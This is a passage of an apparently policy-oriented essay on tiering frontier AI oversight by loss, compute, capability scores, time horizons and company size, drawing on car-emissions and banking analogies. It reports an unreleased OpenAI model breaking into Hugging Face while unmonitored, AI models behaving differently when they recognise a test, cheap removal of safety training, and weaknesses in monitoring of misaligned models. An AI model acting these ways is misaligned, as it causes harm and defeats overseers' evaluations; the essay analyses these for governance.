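If companies stopped lowering their loss, their models would still improve. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a LessWrong post of 30 November, estimates how fast. Ivanov used *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, because outsiders can measure their loss directly. His sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each one's base model on web pages, code and other text, all of it newer than the models' training data, and then fitted the equation

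ECI score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open-weight reasoning models gained as a group. A fixed loss therefore corresponds to a more capable model each year. At these rates, a gain that would normally take two years would take nearly four under a loss limit.

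The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result changes little with the kind of text Ivanov uses. That partly answers critics who thought OpenAI's choice of code had distorted its curve. But 19 models is a small sample, and the estimate changes more when he looks at a single developer. He is also unsure that it applies to companies such as OpenAI, whose models are not open. The largest uncertainty is how companies would respond. During those 18 months they could divide their effort between pretraining and later training as they liked. Under a limit they would move researchers and chips to later training, which would probably speed up, so Ivanov treats a halving as the most that a limit could achieve.

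Larsen and colleagues would also limit research into better pretraining methods. Otherwise, researchers would go on discovering methods that their companies could not use, and much of the delayed progress could arrive at once if a company broke the agreement or a rival stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still favour OpenAI's proposal, because it would gain some time and companies could add to it later.

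### Loss compared with compute

On the day Kaplan published his reply, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. These include models that set records for capability. The American threshold would therefore miss most of the 2026 Claude models, as 机器之心 notes. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run. A limit on loss would avoid this problem, because a more efficient algorithm lowers the loss. But both limits would miss the effect of letting a finished model think for longer, which changes neither its pretraining loss nor its training compute.

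Compute is easier to compare between companies than loss, because an operation is the same at OpenAI and Anthropic, while loss depends on how each company splits text into tokens. The three words in the tea example have a total loss of 2.30, or 0.77 per token if each word is one token. A company whose software split "into" in two would spread the same total over four tokens and report 0.58 per token. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic, which uses more tokens per word, would look closer to any fixed limit than it is. Measuring loss per character removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy.

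The choice of text is harder to settle. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company tests on its own private sample. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared sample. It would have to stay secret, or developers might train on it, though that would backfire by bringing them closer to the limit. The tester would also need the base model from before post-training. Ivanov could get base models that their developers had published, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private. Evaluators working inside the two companies could run the test if the companies gave them access to those models.

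## Capability scores in AI developers' safety frameworks

Training compute and pretraining loss both leave out part of what a finished model can do. A capability score comes from testing the finished model, so it includes gains from reinforcement learning, and from extra thinking time if the tester allows it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began using such scores to sort their own models in 2023 and 2024, when no law required it. Legislators have since built on the practice. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California's SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and lets public bodies check that evidence.

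### From a named danger to a safeguard

Each company starts from a particular danger, such as an amateur making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. It then sets a threshold by describing how capable a model would have to be for that danger to become serious. Since the threshold is a description, not a number, the company also has to choose tests and decide what results would mean that a model fits it. If a model does, the company must add safeguards before going further.

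OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI holds back a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. For cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

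Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *critical capability levels* and sets a lower *alert threshold* for its early-warning tests, to leave time to prepare. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, though Google judged it was still below the critical level.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

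### Claude Opus 4 and the risk Anthropic couldn't rule out

Until May 2025 Anthropic kept all its models at ASL-2. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts marked the plans. According to the system card, the test report published with the model, people with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%, about two and a half times as high. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, averaged 42%. The margins of error were about 13 points either way, and writing a good plan does not show that someone could carry it out.

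Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold. It said it could not rule this out for Opus 4, though it had not concluded that the model had crossed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed the company to release a model that was far enough below the thresholds. It also allowed the release of a model that had crossed one, if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment showed that the model needed nothing stricter. Opus 4 did not clearly meet the first condition, so Anthropic treated it as if it had crossed a threshold and released it under ASL-3 on 22 May. Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

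The new safeguards included programs that scan questions and answers for help with weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model, which make the model harder to steal. Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) records that version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, while the previous version had excluded only those working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been. But a company that writes its own tiers can change one eight days before it first applies, which no legislature could do.

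The decision itself was sensible. When a test leaves real doubt about a mass-casualty weapon, a false negative can do much more harm than a false positive. In this case, a false positive meant some extra computing and blocked questions for a few biologists.

### New policies at Anthropic and OpenAI

A rule that triggers safeguards whenever a company can't rule out a danger works well for the first model or two, but after that the company can rule out less and less. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was still below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

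Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced a roadmap of safety goals, regular *Risk Reports* that estimate the danger from all its models together, and outside reviews of those reports. It also dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarises an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin counts this among the company's failings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

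Anthropic still has thresholds, but it keeps revising them. Its threshold for AI research is now met when AI contributes enough to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, since some readers thought it meant researchers' productivity. In May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

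OpenAI made a decision similar to the Opus 4 one in August 2026. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on 1 September that further tests had confirmed Astra as the company's first Critical model. If OpenAI had waited for a firm result, Astra would have spent more than three weeks in the wrong tier.

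The stricter tier added computing and delays. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. The company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. It did so partly because of Astra and partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring that model because it had underestimated its capabilities. This was a false negative, and the harm occurred before anyone outside the company could use the model. OpenAI is now revising its framework to cover training as well as release.

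### One model with two scores

A capability score depends on both the model and the test setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose rules a model has to work out as it goes. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The software around the model would therefore have determined whether it fell above or below a legal threshold of 80%.

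ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test for anything dangerous, but dangerous skills depend on the setup too. Suppose a model breaks into a computer on 10% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt records a score of 10%. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

or 88%. An attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked and keep trying until it does, so 88% may be the more relevant figure. In October 2024, after a year of running its own tests, Anthropic disclosed that some of them had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

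Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also hide its capabilities. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Toh and Jain argue that when anyone can download a model, testing the original reveals little about modified copies.

A regulator could write one test setup into law, but that setup would soon be out of date, and developers would know exactly what to prepare for. The regulator could instead require each tester to get the best performance they can out of a model. That is closer to what an attacker would do, but two honest testers could then report quite different scores.

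### Time horizons

METR, the evaluation group that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, compares the difficulty of different tasks by how long they take people. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon measures the model's ability, not how long it is allowed to work unsupervised.

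METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, and then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. If t is the time an expert needs and h is the model's time horizon, the curve can take the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

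*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If k were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 99% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, 80% of those that take 6.75 hours, and one in eleven of those that take 270 hours. An employer who needs reliable work would care most about the 99% figure, but a success rate of one in eleven might be enough for an attacker.

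Suppose a regulator set a threshold at 270 hours, ten times today's level, to leave some room. At the current pace, the best models would reach it in

(log 10 ÷ log 2) × 3.6 ≈ 12 months

In the two years that the FRONTIER Act would allow between reviews, the time horizon would grow about a hundredfold at this pace.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would alter the 12 months by about one month. The horizons themselves are less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The threshold would still last a year, but "270 hours" might mean anything from 117 to 620 hours of expert work.

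In March 2025, when the longest horizon was about an hour, a cautious regulator might have set the threshold at ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February 2026, but the estimate was very imprecise because the model had solved so much of the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so neither the regulator nor Anthropic could have shown which side of the threshold the model was on.

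Harder tasks narrow the interval, but they take a long time to calibrate. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks lasting 270 hours would take METR 27,000 hours of skilled work, or about 15 years for one person. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the new set are already mostly estimates, and that models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked the models to design evaluations that it could use in its own research, and its staff found none good enough.

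*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. In the company figures, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam inferred those estimates from a general capability index, and employees may give AI the jobs they are stuck on, so the true gap could be much smaller. However, it would have to shrink more than 30-fold to disappear.

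### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Car regulators have dealt with a similar gap for decades. The European Union used to measure a new car's carbon dioxide emissions on rollers in a laboratory, over a gentle 20-minute cycle, and many governments based car taxes on the result. In its *From Laboratory to Road* series, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared the official figures with the fuel drivers actually burned. Real emissions were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2015.

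Over those years the official average for new cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to about 120, a drop of 29%. With the gap added back, the average fell from about 185 to about 170, or 8%. Manufacturers got much of the difference through small, legal advantages, such as testing cars with fully charged batteries in a warm laboratory. Every firm had to use them because its rivals did.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, drove diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments and found that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised the laboratory test and fully turned on the pollution controls only during it. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. AI models can also behave differently when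 they recognise a test, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own assessment.

From 2017 the EU introduced a tougher laboratory test and added a road test. These changes closed much of the gap, but the ICCT later found it growing again in Germany, from about 8% for cars first registered in 2018 to 14% for cars first registered in 2022.

Laboratory tests made cars look cleaner than they were, but METR's tasks seem to make models look more capable at office work than they are, so a regulator who relied on them would get false positives. I would be wary of discounting scores for cyberattacks in the same way.

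 A break-in either works or fails, so it resembles METR's checkable tasks more than it resembles office work.

Kaplan argued that a company would have to sell a worse product to lower its score on a general capability index. That deterrent is weaker for tests of dangerous skills, because few customers pay for a model that is good at planning a biological attack. A developer can lower its score on these tests without secret software by training the model to refuse, allowing one attempt per question and stopping the search for dangerous skills early.

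### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. In October, METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

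Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

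If a model is judged safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, that conclusion soon becomes outdated. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, July's models were already well behind the newest ones when the review came out.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Risk Report. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests.

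In November the two organisations disagreed about whether the July models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Experts at both organisations had seen much of the same private data and still disagreed, whereas a drone owner can find out which mass tier applies with kitchen scales.

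### Closer to the harm, but later

Even so, there is a strong case for using capability scores to tier oversight. Most of the tricks that get a developer under a compute threshold, such as distillation or model expansion, don't remove the capability, so a good test can still detect it. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons also measures a danger that concerns legislators, whereas a model trained with 10²⁶ operations may be dangerous or harmless. Toh and Jain rank training compute, ordinary benchmarks and tests of dangerous skills in rising order of both accuracy and cost. They would give the tests of dangerous skills the most weight in deciding which models need the tightest control.

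Capability scores come late because nobody can test a model before it exists, and the Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing. Testing at intervals during training and acting at an alert threshold, as Google DeepMind does, can reduce the delay but not remove it. Testing also takes a few weeks of expert work on each model, which the largest companies can afford but a university or a small start-up can't. Both problems are reasons to keep a cheaper first filter, such as compute or company size.

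Test results can still be disputed, so it matters who runs the test. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but without independent checks. Regulators have authority but tend to be slow and crude. They prefer the third arrangement, in which an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, certifies each model's tier against published tests.

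Private evaluators now fill part of that role. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR and three other groups.

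Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is too small and too socially close to the people it would be checking, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR discloses some of those social ties, but its findings so far have not been flattering to Anthropic, which is some evidence against favoritism. The objection that METR depends on Anthropic for access is harder to answer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

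Outsiders caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions because they could test its cars without the company's permission. Researchers can similarly test a released AI model, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one. A public body with a legal right of access to unreleased models would be in a much stronger position than testers who depend on an invitation. It could keep trade secrets confidential and still act on what it found. Developers would still have to do much of the testing, since they know best how to get a model to perform, but they would no longer make the final decision on its tier.

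## Company size, from bank assets to AI developers' revenue

Company size is an easy first filter for deciding which AI developers to examine closely. A company's accounts are there before it builds its next model, and outside auditors already check them. American banking law has long sorted banks by size, but in 2023 three banks below its main size threshold failed within two months.

### The $50 billion line and the $250 billion line

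A bank's assets are mostly its loans, bonds and cash. Total assets are a plausible proxy for the damage a bank's failure would do, because a bank with more assets usually owes more to depositors and other banks, who may lose access to their money when it closes. Total assets are also a convenient measure, because American banks report them every quarter and examiners can check them against the bank's records.

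After the financial crisis of 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to apply stricter standards to banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. These groups had to hold more cash and easily sold bonds, plan how they would be wound up if they failed, and undergo stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a hypothetical recession.

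Regional banks complained that the $50 billion line put a plain lender with $60 billion in assets in the same tier as JPMorgan Chase, which had more than $2 trillion. In 2018 Congress raised the line to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Adjusting for the American economy's growth since 2010, about 37% in dollar terms, would have raised the line only to about $69 billion, so most of the increase came from Congress changing its mind about which banks were dangerous.

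The old $50 billion line had also affected how banks grew. The parent of New York Community Bank ended 2016 with $48.9 billion in assets and 2017 with $49.1 billion, and it sold loans to stay under the line. Selling loans is only partly gaming, because the bank does become smaller, just as a drone does become lighter when its manufacturer reduces its weight.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held the cash of technology start-ups. Its assets tripled from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year it had about $209 billion in assets, well below the $250 billion threshold. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

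On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion on 10 March, when California's regulator closed the bank. Signature Bank, with $110 billion in assets, failed that weekend, and First Republic, with about $230 billion, failed on 1 May. The government guaranteed all deposits at the first two banks because it feared the panic would spread, so a bank with less than $250 billion in assets could evidently endanger the system.

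That April, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own part in the failure. It blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, and its own supervisors for underestimating the bank's problems and doing too little about those they found. It also blamed the way it had carried out the 2018 law. Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision, wrote that a shift in policy had impeded supervision by "reducing standards" (quoted in bankregblog, *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*). The Fed estimated that under the old rules the bank would have been 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

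American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* argues that the Fed wrongly blamed the 2018 reform instead of inflation and its own interest-rate increases. The blogger at bankregblog calls the conclusions about weaker supervision the most interesting and the most nebulous in the Fed's review. Fed staff wrote the review in under seven weeks, and the Fed warned in the preface that longer work could lead to different conclusions.

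The critics are probably right that the old rules would not have stopped the run. Correcting a 17% shortfall in liquid assets would not have saved a bank whose customers tried to withdraw four-fifths of their deposits in two days. The Fed's stress tests at the time also assumed low interest rates, so they would have missed the losses on bonds. But under the $50 billion threshold, the bank would have entered the strict tier before its assets tripled, and supervisors would have had years more to notice the problem. Under the new rules, its first stress test by the Fed was due in 2024, three years after it passed $100 billion.

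Total assets also didn't reflect Silicon Valley Bank's unusual features, which were its rapid growth, its uninsured deposits and its many customers in one industry. The Fed did use measures other than size. For instance, it moved banks with more than $100 billion in assets into a stricter category if they had $75 billion or more in short-term borrowing from financial markets. Silicon Valley Bank's deposits didn't push it over that threshold either.

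Barr concluded that the Fed should revise its rules for banks of this size, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*. His successor, Michelle Bowman, is more concerned about thresholds that have become too strict. She testified on 1 December 2026 that some dollar thresholds had not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Fed is working on a proposal to adjust the thresholds in its own rules every five years.

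### Thirteen indicators in one score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree on international standards, uses a more elaborate measure for the world's largest banks. It gives each one a score for *systemic importance*, roughly the harm its failure would do to the global financial system. The score combines 13 indicators in five categories, each worth 20%:

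| Category | Indicators and their weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims (10%), foreign liabilities (10%) |
| Ties to other financial firms | Money owed by them (6.67%), money owed to them (6.67%), securities issued (6.67%) |
| Services that are hard to replace | Assets held for clients (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
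| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives (6.67%), assets that are hard to value (6.67%), securities held for trading or sale (6.67%) |

For each indicator, the Committee works out the bank's share of the total for a sample of about 75 banks, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). It then multiplies each share by its weight and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × share₁ + weight₂ × share₂ + … + weight₁₃ × share₁₃

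A bank that scores 130 or more is a *global systemically important bank*, or G-SIB, and must have extra capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The extra requirement starts at 1% of the bank's *risk-weighted assets*, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily. It rises to 1.5% at a score of 230, 2% at 330, and further at higher scores.

Suppose a bank has a score of 235 and holds 6% of the sample's derivatives. Those derivatives contribute 0.0667 × 600, or about 40 points, to its score. If the bank cuts them by a quarter, its score falls by nearly 10 points to just under 226, which puts it in a lower tier. If it has €500 billion in risk-weighted assets, it then needs €2.5 billion less capital.

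### Smaller balance sheets at year end

Banks have reported most of these indicators as of the last day of the financial year. A bank can therefore reduce its score by cutting its activity in late December and resuming in January, a practice known as *window-dressing*.

Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used confidential quarterly data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks close to a score threshold, which had most to gain from a small reduction, with banks further away, before and after the capital requirements began to take effect in 2016. Year-end falls alone would prove little, because business slows over Christmas anyway. The two groups behaved much alike before 2016, but afterwards the banks close to a threshold cut their derivatives significantly more.

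The paper attributes to the scoring system year-end cuts of about €30 trillion in the contracts' face value, which is about 5% of the global total and about half of the year-end fall. The contracts use face value only to calculate payments, so the money at stake is far smaller. The evidence for repos, a kind of short-term secured loan, was weaker. The banks that cut most tended to end up just below a threshold, a pattern called bunching. Banks that expected to be slightly above a threshold cut less, perhaps because supervisors can overrule the score and move a bank back up.

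Window-dressing also changed which banks got extra duties. Naylor and colleagues cite research by Garcia and others on European banks from 2014 to 2020, which estimated that window-dressing lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks and allowed three to avoid G-SIB status. *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, a study by Pliszka and Schlam from Germany's central bank, also found signs of window-dressing.

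The banks dispute this. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, from the Financial Services Forum, a lobby group for the largest American banks, finds no "incontrovertible evidence" and suggests other causes, such as tax planning and the renewal of contracts. Those causes might explain why banks in general shrink in December, but not why the ones near a threshold began to shrink more once the capital requirements took effect. The Institute of International Finance, a trade association, argues more convincingly in IIF (2024) that a bank can't be sure of its score in advance, because each score depends on what all the other banks do. But a bank can allow for this by aiming well below the threshold, as the banks that cut the most seem to have done.

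In March 2024 the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed replacing year-end figures with averages over the year, preferably of daily values. If a bank cuts its derivatives by a quarter for the last four days of the year, its year-end figure falls by 25% but its daily average falls by only about 0.3%. The trade association preferred quarter-end figures, which banks already collect. An average of four quarter-ends would fall by about 6% in this example, and a bank could lower it by the full 25% by making the same cut at the end of every quarter.

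Experience with another capital rule suggests that daily averages discourage banks from shrinking temporarily at quarter-end. European banks could apply that rule to their quarter-end positions, while banks in some other places had to use daily averages. The European banks withdrew from the repo market at quarter-end significantly more than the others did.

On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against window-dressing and began consulting on the whole scoring method. Banks too small for the main sample must also publish their indicators if their exposures exceed €200 billion. Raising that threshold to €350 billion could spare 24 of these banks, about 60% of the group, from publishing, according to *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting* (Walker, 2026).

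Combining indicators did not make the score hard to game. Banks cut their derivatives, which make up less than 7% of the score, because they could do so quickly, and did not reduce the indicators that were harder to change.

### The $500 million revenue test

American AI laws use revenue instead of assets. In California, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has some basic duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The strictest duties apply only if it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These include writing, publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois use the same test, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

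California counts a developer's revenue together with that of its *affiliates*, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that are under the same control. Google DeepMind therefore counts as large through Alphabet's advertising sales, whatever it earns from AI. A large company can't avoid being counted as large by moving its research into a subsidiary with no revenue. But a shareholder without control is not an affiliate, so a start-up can accept billions in investment from a large technology company and still count as small.

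The test counts all revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so it measures a company's ability to afford the duties more than the danger its models pose. That suits a legislature that wants to protect start-ups.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered a model only if the computing for its training had cost more than $100 million. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this test with California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the two states to have a common standard. The cost test was also flawed because it depended on chip prices. At $2 per H100 hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If chip rental became 30% cheaper, the same run would cost $98 million, which would exempt the developer without making its model any safer.

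Revenue is harder to shrink for a reporting date than a bank's derivatives because it accumulates over the whole year. AI companies also have little reason to try. A bank may save billions by dropping a tier, but an AI company that gave up 2% of $500 million in sales would lose $10 million, probably more than it costs to write and publish a safety plan. I expect little bunching just below $500 million unless the duties become much heavier.

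The test can lag behind a company's growth, however. A company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 won't count as large until January 2028. Silicon Valley Bank also grew faster than its regulatory requirements increased, and AI companies can grow faster than banks.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that company size should be used for much more than exempting start-ups. They want the law to regulate large AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

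They compare AI with banking. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because a finished drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products change constantly, and a mistake inside the bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. AI developers also keep changing their models after release and have to keep defending them against new attacks.

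Rules about individual models would miss risks that don't come from any one model. A foreign government could steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee could sabotage the systems that monitor a company's AI. A company could also combine many small models, each below a compute threshold, into a powerful system.

Regulating companies also avoids having to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. A developer could report regularly on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against making dangerous abilities the trigger for regulation, because that would give developers a reason not to look for them; a spending threshold would not.

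The state laws partly follow this idea. They impose some duties on the company as a whole, but only if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. A company is in the strictest tier only if it exceeds both the revenue and compute thresholds, so it can stay out by remaining under one of them, much as Nvidia kept its A800 chip outside export controls. A company with $50 billion in revenue could avoid the strictest tier if it never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a spending threshold would probably still cover it.

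A stronger form of company regulation would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. The executive branch is considering one for AI, according to Lawfare, a site on law and national security. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, under the supervision of a government agency. Critics expect that the industry would capture such a body or be stifled by its rules. Careful design can deal with both problems, according to Lawfare.

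### Dangerous models from companies with few sales

An AI company can have a lot of money without selling anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 and had no product. At the rental price above, $3 billion would pay for about 20 training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Such a company would fall below a revenue threshold even if it built the most capable model. A spending threshold would cover it once it spent enough in a year, so spending seems the better measure of size for tiering oversight.

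State-backed developers are harder to classify under either test. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, has released its Falcon models for anyone to download. A government can fund a laboratory that has no sales, and can supply it with chips and electricity that never appear in its accounts. American states would also have trouble enforcing their rules against a foreign government.

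A related problem is that a developer that gives its model away may earn less than one that sells access to an equally capable model, yet create a greater hazard. The seller can monitor its customers and cut off those who misuse the model. A developer that releases the weights earns nothing from most downloads and can't recall the copies, and users can cheaply remove the safety training. The revenue test still covers Meta's open models, because Meta has other income, but not those of an independent start-up.

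Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about accounting tricks than about the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well below any size threshold. They expect courts to see through attempts to split a research budget between subsidiaries, as banking regulators already do with tests of common control. They think the largest developers would still need special oversight if such abilities spread, but admit that they have no very good answer for the other companies.

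How soon that happens depends partly on what drives progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that while progress came from ever larger pretraining runs, regulators could find the leading companies by tracking scarce chips and energy. It argues that this period may be ending. If smaller companies can build dangerous models with better methods, a regulator that watches only the largest companies will miss more of those models each year.

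Some harms grow with a company's sales. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses rely on one company's AI, a single successful attack on it could disrupt much of the economy. But someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs only one account, and a model can do damage before it has any customers, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it broke into Hugging Face.

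## User numbers in platform and AI law

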